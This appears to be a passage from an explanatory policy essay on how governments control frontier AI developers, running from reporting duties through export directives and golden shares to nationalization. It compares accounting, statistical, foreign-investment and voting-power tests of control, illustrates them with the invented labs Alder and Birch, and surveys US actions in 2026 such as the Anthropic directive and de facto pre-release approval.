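# State control over frontier AI developers: the degrees from regulation to ownership

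## Who makes the decisions in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Governments have begun to take over some of these companies' decisions, and their options range from requiring companies to file reports to full state ownership.

Ownership is a poor guide to control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Under Intel's published terms, the government got no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it promised to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. The shares therefore give it no way to stop an Intel product. The government owned no part of Anthropic, yet on 12 June 2026 it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced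 the same day that complying required it to disable both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

The main question about any form of state control is who decides what. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, divides this into who has custody of the models, who authorizes their release, who controls access and who has the final say. On that view, seizing a company is only the most extreme of many degrees of state control. Much of the current debate is about arrangements just short of seizure, in which the company stays private but state control approaches nationalization. Some writers call this soft nationalization, though the term is disputed.

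### What there is to control

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights start out random. In a training run, the developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model predicts the data a little better each time. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. When the run ends, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the model and the right hardware can run it, even without the developer's consent, so security officials care a great deal about where the weights are and who can access them.

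The second asset is hardware. Training and running a model both take computing power, or "compute", which comes from data centres full of specialized chips. Developers depend on a handful of large cloud companies for much of it, so a state can sometimes gain leverage over a developer through its cloud provider. The Cairo Review essay suggests that cloud providers may become regulators of a sort, and cites press reports that Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a problem with Fable 5.

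Staff also have influence because they can resign. Model weights are easy to copy, but a small number of researchers and engineers hold much of the knowledge needed to train a better model. The Cairo Review gives this as a main reason why Beijing, which has far more power over its companies than Washington, may prefer to steer its AI developers rather than seize them. A nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

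Using these assets involves separate decisions, and a state may want control over some of them but not others. They include whether to start a training run, how large to make it, what the model should refuse to do, and how to use the model inside the company, for example to write code or help with research on its successor. Internal use can begin well before release, so a government that can only block releases has no control over it.

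A developer can release a model more or less widely. It can give the model to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with an early version of Mythos, which went only to technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. It can also sell public access while keeping the weights on servers it controls, or publish the weights. The choice matters a good deal for state control because a company can withdraw access to a model it hosts within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An order like the one of June 2026 therefore works only if the developer can still cut off access to the model.

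Developers also choose their customers and set terms for them. Some terms are technical, such as safeguards that make a model refuse to help with a cyberattack. Users try to get round these safeguards with methods known as jailbreaks. Other terms are contractual. Anthropic supplied its models to the US military on the condition that the military not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and a dispute followed over whether a supplier may set such limits.

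Finally, profits have the least to do with any of the decisions above, although they are what most people think of first when they hear that a state has bought into a company.

### Owning, deciding and profiting

Ownership is legal title to a company, usually in the form of shares. A decision right is the power to settle a given question, such as whether to release a model. A cash-flow right is a claim on the company's profits or on its value at sale. An ordinary share carries a little of both rights, but lawyers can separate them almost at will. The US government's stake in Intel is close to a pure cash-flow right, because the government gains or loses as the share price moves but leaves nearly all the decisions that affect the price to others. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the government's 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion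 at the stock's record close in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November.

The idea that a company's owners may not be the people who make its decisions is an old one. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made it famous in 1932 with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Means had set out much of the evidence a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). He distinguished an owner's interests in an enterprise, meaning the benefits the owner expects from it, from the owner's powers over it. He observed that people had rarely made this distinction because the same person usually had both. In his example of an exception, a child who inherits a business has the interests while a guardian has the powers. Means defined ownership as having the interests, control as having the powers, and management as actually running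 the firm.

Means then tried to find out who controlled the 200 largest American corporations at the end of 1929, excluding banks and insurers. He defined control as the power to choose a majority of the board. Managers controlled 44 per cent of the companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. Shares in these companies were spread among so many holders that the existing management could in effect pick its own successors. Only 11 per cent of the companies, with 6 per cent of the wealth, had a person or compact group who owned half the stock or more. Others were controlled through a legal device. The Van Sweringen brothers, for example, used layers of holding companies to control eight railroads with over $2 billion in assets, using less than $20 million of their own money. Means admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses, and later scholars have disputed how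 general the pattern was. Brian Cheffins and Steven Bank surveyed the historical literature in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009). They accepted that American companies vary but still judged the separation of ownership and control a sound reference point. The distinction between interests and powers holds whatever the right count for 1929.

Means's test fits a state less well. The US government chose no directors at Anthropic, and nobody studying the board would have learned that the government could take a product off the market. Means mentioned the government's powers to tax and police only in passing, alongside the influence of customers and suppliers, and he reserved the word "control" for the major powers over a firm. He also allowed for an exception, a bank that dictates policy to a company deep in its debt without appointing anyone. A government with a legal hold over a developer's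 main product looks much more like that bank than like a shareholder.

No contract can list everything that might happen. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) therefore distinguishes specific rights, which are written into the contract, from residual rights, which cover everything else, and it defines ownership as holding the residual rights. In its simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the publisher wants a second run that the contract doesn't cover, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

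It might seem that this hardly matters, since two sensible people will agree on a second run if there is money in it. In the model they do. Each firm's manager first makes an investment $a_i$ that no contract can pin down, such as the effort of building a good business. Later the production choices $q_1$ and $q_2$ come up, which nobody could have specified in advance, and manager $i$ ends up with a benefit

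$$B_i[a_i,\ \phi_i(q_1, q_2)],$$

where $\phi_i$ stands for the way the two choices together affect firm $i$. The owner of each firm's assets has the right to make that firm's choice, but the managers can bargain over it once the situation is clear, and they always reach the efficient result. Ownership settles what happens if the bargaining fails, and through that it settles how they share the gain.

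Suppose the second run would bring the publisher $100 and cost $60 to print. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse the job, and an even split of the $40 gain leaves the publisher with $20. If the publisher owns the press, he pays the $60 and keeps all $40. The books get printed either way, but a publisher who expects to give up half the gain has less reason to work at finding readers beforehand. The wrong allocation of residual rights therefore does harm by reducing that early effort.

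Nobody can specify in advance what an AI model two generations from now will be able to do, so any contract or statute about AI leaves a great deal open, and the holder of the residual rights decides what to do about it. The June 2026 directive took one specific right from Anthropic, the choice of who could use two models, and left the company every right it didn't mention. In a full takeover, the state would hold every right except those it chose to give back. Grossman and Hart argue that an owner cannot bind himself to intervene only when it would help, because residual powers are by definition the ones nobody could spell out beforehand. By the same reasoning, a government that took over a lab and promised to leave its researchers alone could not put that promise fully in writing, and the researchers would know this.

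The theory has limits here because it treats the state's power only as an exception: an owner holds whatever rights he has not given away and the government has not "taken by force". It also assumes that both sides have the same information and can bargain at no cost. Anthropic and the government were hardly negotiating as equals when the company received its directive, in a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern.

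### The American bodies

Most of the cases so far come from the United States, where a few bodies turn up again and again.

- The Commerce Department is responsible for trade and industry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreign countries and foreign persons.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of Commerce, evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily.
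- The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for military use. It includes the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks and defends American government ones.
- The White House Super Intelligence Force is a temporary task force on AI policy that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026.

The Force is the newest of these and the hardest to classify. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its heads are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and antitrust. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day window that runs into February 2027, and the members first commissioned a report on AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force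 gets to work*). Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gave the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security roles in the deployment of frontier models, alongside the Pentagon. No single American official has clear authority over model releases, and The Cairo Review says that agencies, cloud providers and the White House improvised the handling of Fable 5.

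### The forms of control

The table is ordered roughly by strength, from duties to inform the state to the transfer of the company. There are exceptions. A passive stake comes late in the table although it gives the state no decisions, and an export-control directive comes earlier although it can cut off all of a product's customers overnight.

| Form of control | What it is | Decision it moves to the state |
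|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | A requirement to tell the state about training runs or test results | What the state gets to know |
| Pre-release testing | Government evaluation of a model before the public has it | When officials first see a model and, if the company waits for them, when it comes out |
| Licence | Official permission that a company must have before it acts | Whether to release a model, or even to train it |
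| Embedded official | A government employee or appointee with standing access inside the company | What the company can keep to itself from day to day |
| Security requirement | Rules for guarding weights and vetting staff | Who may go near the models |
| Exclusive contract | A purchase that reserves a model or service for the state | Which customers the company serves |
| Supply chain risk designation | A finding that restricts a supplier's products in government work | Whether the company can sell into that work |
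| Export-control directive | An order against giving a technology to foreign persons without a licence | Which foreign persons may use a model |
| Defense Production Act order | An order under a 1950 statute on industry and national defence | Whose orders the company fills first, or what it must disclose |
| Passive stake | Shares whose holder gives up most say over management | None; a share of the profits moves |
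| Golden share | A special share with a veto over listed matters | The matters on the list |
| Forced merger | A combination that the state brings about by order, threat or subsidy | Whether the company stays independent, and with whom it combines |
| Conservatorship | Legal control by a public body that is supposed to preserve the company and hand it back | All of them, for a time |
| Hard nationalization | Transfer of ownership to the state | All of them, along with the profits |

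## How to measure a state's control over a private firm

The forms of control in the table above are ordered only roughly from weak to strong, because there is no agreed unit of control. Measuring control by shareholdings alone can mislead. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, studied companies that governments had sold off and found that governments still controlled 62.4 per cent of them at the end of 2000. Governments tended to keep large shareholdings in civil-law countries and golden shares in common-law countries, so counting only ordinary shares would understate government control in the latter. When Bortolotti and Faccio counted both devices, they found no link between a country's legal tradition and the extent of government control.

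Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, face a similar problem when they decide whether a shareholder with less than half the votes controls a company. They can use a formal test, such as a fixed percentage of the votes, or a functional test of who gets their way in practice. Laster (2026) argues in *How To Evaluate Non-Majority Control* that the functional approach has dominated since at least 1912 and that the formal one is a recent innovation. But Delaware's legislature has now written a formal definition of a controlling stockholder into its corporate law. Companies can plan around a formal test more easily, but a test based on votes would miss the control of a state that owns no shares and can still stop a product.

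Statisticians, accountants and national-security officials have each written a test of control to settle a different question, and none of them had AI companies in mind.

### Eight signs of a public corporation

The United Nations' *The System of National Accounts (SNA)* describes the SNA as the international standard for measuring economic activity. Statisticians who follow it must assign companies to sectors of the economy, one sector per company, so they need to know whether a government controls each company. A company under government control is a public corporation, even if private investors own most of it. In the 2025 edition, the United Nations' *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)* defines control as the ability to determine a company's "general corporate policy", meaning its key financial and operating policies, and gives eight indicators of control.

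| Indicator | What points to government control |
|---|---|
| Voting majority | Public bodies together hold more than half the votes |
| Board | They can appoint or remove most of the directors; a veto over nominees may also count |
| Key staff | They choose the chief executive, chair or finance director |
| Key committees | Their members form a majority on committees that set the main policies |
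| Golden share | Its powers let the government determine general policy, and the circumstances that trigger those powers have arisen |
| Regulation | The rules are so tight that they effectively dictate how the company does business |
| Dominant customer | The company sells only to public bodies, and public influence stops it from choosing others |
| Lending | The government sets stricter conditions than a bank would set for a healthy borrower, or nobody else would lend |

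A single indicator can be enough, and several weak ones can add up to control. The final decision is a matter of judgement.

The definition and the eight indicators come from the 2008 edition. The UN received 50 comments on the 2025 draft, but its *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* lists no change to the substance of the test for governments. The IMF held its own consultation in March 2026, and its subsequent *GFSM 2014 update Proposed Recommendations Document* states that the final version will differ from the one then online only in editorial changes.

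Statisticians have in effect adopted a formal test of control for private owners and kept a functional one for states. In the 2008 United Nations chapter, a company was another's parent if it controlled most of the votes, or if it was a shareholder with the right to appoint or remove most of the directors. The 2025 draft keeps only the first criterion. It states that private control in practice means more than 50 per cent of the voting power, while government control may require a broader set of indicators.

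Even the functional test would miss a good deal of state control over an AI company. Laws that apply to a whole industry don't count as control, since otherwise every bank and airline would be a public corporation. A law requiring frontier developers to get a licence before releasing a model would therefore not count, although it would give the state the most important decision in the industry. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic is harder to classify because it named one company's models. Statisticians would probably still leave Anthropic in the private sector, since the directive took over one decision and left the company's general policy alone. They are also supposed to disregard powers that a government has only in exceptional conditions, such as wars and natural disasters, but many of the powers that matter for frontier AI are emergency powers.

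Another difficulty is that the SNA separates corporate policy from technical judgement. In its example of a company that certifies aircraft as airworthy, the government may set the criteria, which is corporate policy, but the company's experts decide whether a particular aircraft passes. An AI developer can't separate the two as easily, because whether a new model is safe enough to release is a technical judgement that may also be the company's biggest commercial decision of the year. A government that overruled the engineers on releases, but left the budget and the board alone, would have a great deal of power that the SNA's definition barely covers.

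The customer indicator is also hard to meet. If a private customer accounts for even a minority of a company's sales, statisticians usually infer that the company makes some decisions independently, and so do not treat it as controlled. A lab that earned nine-tenths of its revenue from a defence ministry and the rest from private customers would normally count as independent on this indicator.

### Power and returns

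Accountants need a test of control for another reason. A parent company has to publish accounts for its whole group, and without a rule it could leave out a subsidiary with embarrassing debts. The international rule is IFRS 10, an accounting standard issued in May 2011 and in force since 2013, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 10*. An investor must include another company in its accounts if it has all of the following, as the accounting firm BDO sets out:

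- power over the company, which means the present ability to direct the activities that most affect its returns
- exposure, or rights, to variable returns, so that the investor does better or worse as the company does
- the ability to use the power to affect those returns

The third requirement, the link, excludes people who use power on someone else's behalf. A fund manager may choose all of a fund's investments and earn a fee that rises with the fund's value, yet still act mainly as an agent for its investors. Means's guardian, who runs a business that belongs to a child, would fail the test for much the same reason. Accountants must also reassess control whenever the facts change, and they can find control where nobody directs the company through voting rights, as IFRS Community's *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)* notes.

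IFRS 10, an accounting standard for companies, defines control as requiring both power over a firm and a financial return from it. By that test, the US government controls neither Intel, where it has returns without power, nor Anthropic, where in June 2026 it had power over two products but no share of the profits. This is correct for accounting, because the government should not add Anthropic's revenue to its books. But a state that restricts an AI model usually does so for security rather than money, so a test that requires a financial return will miss most of the ways a state can control a lab.

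### When nine per cent is control and twenty is not

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. A deal comes within the committee's reach if it gives a foreign buyer control. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters in a company. This is much broader than holding a majority of votes, because the power can come from shares, board seats, a special share, a contract or other means.

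The regulation names ten important matters, including mergers, the sale of principal assets, major spending, new lines of business, significant contracts, and the closing or moving of research facilities. The two most relevant to AI developers are the company's policies for handling confidential technical information and the hiring or firing of employees with access to sensitive technology. A foreign investor who could hire or fire the employees with access to the model weights would control the lab under this definition, even with very few shares.

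Some worked examples in the regulation show how little the size of a stake matters:

| What the foreign investor gets | Control? |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent of the voting shares and the right to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 per cent and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 per cent, one of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
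| 20 per cent, an irrevocable agreement to stay passive and two standard minority protections | No |

Standard protections keep a majority from abusing a small investor, for example by letting the investor veto contracts between the company and its majority owners. Intel's published terms make the US government much more like a passive investor with a 20 per cent stake than an active one with 9 per cent.

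More than one party can control a firm at the same time. Suppose two partners each own 49 per cent of an investment partnership, and a general partner with the other 2 per cent makes all the important decisions. Only the general partner has control. If the two large partners gain a veto over major investments and the right to choose the partnership's representatives on other companies' boards, all three have control. Similarly, a state can gain control over an AI company's releases while the founders keep control over nearly everything else.

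This definition comes closest to what an AI case needs, because it starts with particular decisions. But it still gives a yes-or-no answer, so an investor with 9 per cent and a few vetoes has "control", just as the owner of the whole company does. The ten matters it lists are also mostly those of an ordinary corporation. The list doesn't mention starting a training run or deciding what a model should refuse to do, though the definition also covers "similarly important matters". Congress has since gone beyond the yes-or-no question. The Treasury Department rules that implement a later statute also cover some investments that give the investor no control but do give access to certain information, particular rights or a part in decisions.

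### Counting decisive votes

Degrees of control can be measured mathematically, at least for votes. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published a method in 1965 while criticizing local councils that gave their members different numbers of votes. He pointed out that a member's power depends on how often that member's vote changes the result, which can be quite different from their number of votes.

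Suppose four shareholders own 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a company, and a motion needs more than 50 per cent to pass. The state owns the 10 per cent. A coalition is any group that votes in favour, and a member is decisive if the coalition wins with that member and loses without it. If $\eta_i$ is the number of coalitions in which shareholder $i$ is decisive, the Banzhaf index is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

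Seven coalitions win. The table names each shareholder by the size of the holding.

| Winning coalition | Total | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30 | 70 | 40, 30 |
| 40, 20 | 60 | 40, 20 |
| 40, 30, 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 40, 30, 10 | 80 | 40, 30 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 70 | 40, 20 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 60 | 30, 20, 10 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | nobody |

Of the 12 decisive votes, the largest shareholder has five, the next two have three each, and the state has one. The state's index is 1/12, or about 8 per cent, which is fairly close to its share of the company. The holders of 30 and 20 per cent have equal power.

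If the state is given a veto and the shareholdings stay the same, only coalitions that include the state can win, so the first three rows drop out of the table. The state is decisive in all four that remain, and each of the other three shareholders is decisive in two. The total is therefore 10, and the state's index is 4/10. The veto has raised the state's power from 8 to 40 per cent, although the state has bought no shares. The largest shareholder's index has fallen from 5/12 to 2/10, the same as that of the holder of 20 per cent.

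That 40 per cent combines the state's power to block action with its power to start it. The sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971 that the two should be measured separately. The state's veto lets it block all four winning coalitions, so its power to prevent action is complete. Its power to start action is much weaker, because it can turn only four of the 12 losing coalitions, counting the empty one, into winners by joining them. Even with the largest shareholder's support, it has exactly 50 per cent, which isn't enough to pass a motion. The veto has also made it harder for the company to act by reducing the number of winning coalitions from seven to four.

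The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although real shareholders have allies and voting habits. It also does not account for agreements about how to vote. In the first example, a state that had agreed to vote with the board, as the US government largely has at Intel, would have given up the one decisive vote. The index covers only votes, so it is zero for a government that owns no shares, regardless of what that government can order the company to do.

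### Six questions

The control profile is a new method that combines parts of these tests, and no institution uses it. It consists of six questions about any arrangement between a state and a company, and the answers are not combined.

1. Which decisions does the arrangement cover? For an AI developer these include training, internal use, safeguards, release, customers, security, staff and money. As in foreign-investment review, the answer is a list.

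2. May the state know, forbid or direct? A state that may know has a right to information. One that may forbid can stop the company from doing something. One that may direct can make the company do something it would not have chosen. A release veto is a power to forbid, so it can hold back a model but can't make the company build a different one.

3. Does the state act before or after the company does? An order can't recall weights that are already public, and a power that starts at release comes too late to affect internal use.

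4. Does the state follow a fixed rule or act at will? A company can prepare for a rule, for example by running the required tests early. An official who can act at will may ask for something new each time, including things that have little to do with the original purpose. This is the closest a state without shares comes to Grossman and Hart's residual rights.

5. Can the company refuse or leave? The law matters here, and so does the cost. A company may be free to turn down a contract and still go bankrupt if it does. The SNA's authors treat a company as independent if it can choose whether to deal with the government, but they leave open how expensive that choice may be.

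6. Is there an end date? It also matters who can extend it. The SNA has a small example of control that expires: if a government appoints a company's first directors but not their replacements, the company is public only until those first terms end.

### Two invented labs

Alder and Birch are imaginary AI developers of the same size. The state owns 10 per cent of Alder. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it has promised to vote with the board.

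Birch is wholly private. Under an emergency law, a minister may veto the release of any Birch model without giving reasons. The law lapses after two years unless the minister renews it. Birch also gets 80 per cent of its revenue from the defence ministry, under a contract that the ministry can cancel with 60 days' notice.

| Question | Alder's passive stake | Birch's release veto | Birch's main customer |
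|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | None | Whether each model comes out | None on paper; in practice, whatever the ministry cares about |
| Know, forbid or direct? | None, beyond what any shareholder may know | Forbid | Direct, by threatening to leave |
| Before or after? | Neither | Before release, but after training and internal use | Either |
| Fixed rule or at will? | Fixed by the share agreement | At will | At will, with 60 days' notice |
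| Can the company refuse or leave? | It has no orders to refuse, but it can't make the state sell | No | Legally yes, but it would lose most of its revenue |
| End date? | None | Two years, unless the minister renews | None, unless the ministry cancels |

The state clearly has more control over Birch than over Alder, even though it owns none of Birch. Most existing tests would not show this. A statistician would classify Alder as private and probably Birch too, because a fifth of Birch's revenue comes from private customers and the state's veto covers only one kind of decision. An accountant would find that the state controls neither lab, because control requires both power and returns, and the state has only returns at Alder and only power at Birch. If Alder's other shareholders own 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the state's Banzhaf index is 1/12 at Alder and zero at Birch, which ranks the labs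 in the wrong order. Only the foreign-investment test seems likely to distinguish them correctly. If a foreign government had acquired the same rights in two American companies, reviewers would probably find that it controlled the one like Birch but not the one like Alder.

The two forms of control in Birch's columns also reinforce each other. Suppose Birch earns $10 billion a year, $8 billion from the ministry and $2 billion from models that the public can use. The ministry asks for a version without one of the usual safeguards. No law obliges Birch to agree, but the ministry can cancel the $8 billion contract, and the minister can delay the next public model, on which much of the other $2 billion depends. Birch therefore has to consider its entire income before it refuses. It could afford to refuse if the state had only the veto, and if the state had only the contract, Birch could try to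 replace the lost revenue by releasing new models.

The profile describes one arrangement, not everything a government might do. Alder's government could still pass a law giving itself a veto over Alder's models. That veto would be a new power with its own six answers, and it would not come from the 10 per cent stake.

### Why not a single score?

A minister comparing 20 labs, or a researcher following them over ten years, would much rather have one number than six answers. That preference is reasonable. Bortolotti and Faccio could report their 62.4 per cent only because they had classified each company as a yes or a no. They also corrected a misleading picture by combining two forms of control in one measure.

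The simplest score would give each answer from 0 points for the weakest to 2 for the strongest, for a maximum of 12. Alder's stake gets 0 on each of the first four questions, 2 because the company can't make the state sell, and 2 because there is no end date. It scores 4 out of 12 even though it gives the state no power to do anything.

Ties are a worse problem. For example, a permanent law could require a lab to notify the state in advance of all its important decisions, on a standard form.

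- It gets 2 points for breadth, 2 for acting beforehand, 2 because the lab can't refuse and 2 because it never ends.
- It gets none for the power to know, which is the weakest of the three, and none for discretion, because the form is fixed.

The total is 8. Another example is an emergency power that lets an official dictate at will, for 90 days, how the lab releases one model.

- It gets 2 points for the power to direct, 2 for acting beforehand, 2 for discretion and 2 because the lab can't refuse.
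- It gets none for breadth and none for duration.

The total is again 8. But the lab still makes every decision itself under the reporting law, while the official with the emergency power could order it to publish the model's weights. The weights would stay public permanently, even after the power lapsed at 90 days.

Multiplying the points would solve the problem with Alder by making its score zero, but it would also give zero to the reporting law, the 90-day power, and even a complete takeover with a firm end date. Weights could help, but people would reasonably disagree about them. An investor may care most about fixed rules and end dates, while a security official may care most about whether the state can act before release. No set of weights for six separate questions would capture the pressure on Birch, which comes from the combination of two arrangements.

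Numbers work well within a single question, such as how many developers need official approval before they release a model, or how many days they wait for it. A legislature can set a legal threshold without a total score by naming the answers that matter. For example, it could require a court to review any power that lets an official direct a company at will and has no end date. The foreign-investment rules already work roughly this way. A veto over certain matters is enough for control, and a large stake with no say in decisions does not offset it.

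## Reporting duties, pre-release testing and licences

A politician who promises to regulate frontier AI may mean any of four things: requiring developers to report, requiring them to submit models for testing, requiring them to hold a licence, or giving the state power to punish them or order a model off the market after something has gone wrong.

| Power | Decision it moves to the state | What happens to a release if officials do nothing |
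|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | What the company may keep to itself | It goes ahead |
| Duty to be tested | Who examines the model before the public has it | It goes ahead after the test period |
| Punishment or recall | Whether a model stays on the market | It goes ahead |
| Licence | Whether the model comes out at all | It waits |

Officials learn more from a test than from a report, because they don't have to rely on the company's own account. But testers who find something alarming can't stop the release unless another law allows it.

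The last column matters most when an agency is slow. Suppose officials need 60 days to decide whether a model is dangerous. If they only have a power of recall, anyone, including criminals, can use the model during that time, whereas if the developer needs a licence, nobody outside the company can use it. If the agency loses half its staff and takes 120 days instead, the recall system becomes laxer and the licensing system stricter, without any change in the law. A release veto lies between the two, because officials can stop a model before it comes out, but the company may go ahead if it hears nothing.

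### From a reporting duty to a voluntary accord

For AI developers, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was mainly a duty to report. It relied on the Defense Production Act, and The Cairo Review describes what developers of powerful models had to share: the results of their safety tests and information about large computing clusters. Biden set the threshold at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

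$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{26}.$$

The order left all decisions about models with the companies, so a company that reported worrying test results could still have released the model the next day. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules.

Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 directed several agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days, and created no duties for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. One clause states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory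 licensing.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no time limit for the stage between the two releases. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer whose model got stuck at that stage could not sue under the order.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it confidential. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that the process could still influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, identified gaps in what outsiders knew, including which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

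The administration's next step was public. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

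- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The company hires the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The accord therefore gives the state no decision-making power and doesn't guarantee that officials will see the audit results. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves room for future laws.

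The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. No deadline applies to the audit itself, so a company that hires an auditor by 31 December could receive the report in 2028 and still comply.

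Critics had objected to this approach before the accord existed. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate, arguing that voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow. The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

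### De facto licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He believes that the United States already has de facto licensing of frontier models, meaning that companies wait for official approval before a release although no statute requires it. He makes this case most fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

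Conner's main evidence comes from four weeks in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department's export-control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but thinks that together they do.

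Others had reached the same conclusion by the end of June. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the voluntary programme an involuntary preapproval regime. Lee argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the GPT-5.6 delay showed the government was not just singling out Anthropic. OpenAI complied but objected to the precedent, saying it did not want this sort of process to become the "long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

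The accord covers internal controls, audits and boards, but not when a company may release a model. A company that ignores it faces no penalty, which seems to be evidence against Conner. But even if the accord has no effect at all, OpenAI still had good reason to wait in June, because the pressure to wait came from Anthropic's example.

A little arithmetic shows how a request can work like a licence. Let $W$ be what a developer loses by waiting for approval, $L$ what it would lose if the government forced the model off the market after launch, and $p$ the probability of that happening if it launches without approval. If approval removes the risk, a company that cares only about money will wait whenever

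$$pL > W.$$

Suppose that waiting 12 days costs a developer $60 million in sales and a forced withdrawal would cost it $600 million. The developer should wait if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 10 per cent. In late June 2026, with Anthropic's two best models off the market, few executives would have put the chance lower than that. Developers can have this incentive to wait even without fines or threats from officials. But it depends on how likely they think a withdrawal is, so it could fade if the government stopped intervening, even if no rules were repealed.

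*Just Security*, another legal site, doubted in its analysis of the June order that a licensing system could survive, because the administration would need an existing statute or a new law to require permits and courts would immediately frustrate any attempt to do without one. That may well be right about a formal permit, but a court can rule only if somebody sues. OpenAI received a request, agreed to it and launched 12 days later, so it had little to sue over and a strong reason to stay on good terms with the people who would review its next model.

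So Conner's label fits the release of GPT-5.6. It is harder to say how far it fits the whole industry, because the framework is confidential and outsiders cannot count how many models have waited, or for how long. Two sources suggest that the practice is general. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access to their models and continuous consultation about major launches. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, still described approval before release as the administration's current approach. Evidence against Conner's label would be a company that launched after officials had asked it to wait and faced no consequences.

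Calling the process "licensing" overstates the protection OpenAI had. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and gets a decision it can challenge, but OpenAI had no such criteria or decision. In terms of the control profile, officials could forbid a release in advance, at will and with no end date. The government acted against Anthropic after the release, which makes that case a recall.

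### What Congress, California and the EU would each allow

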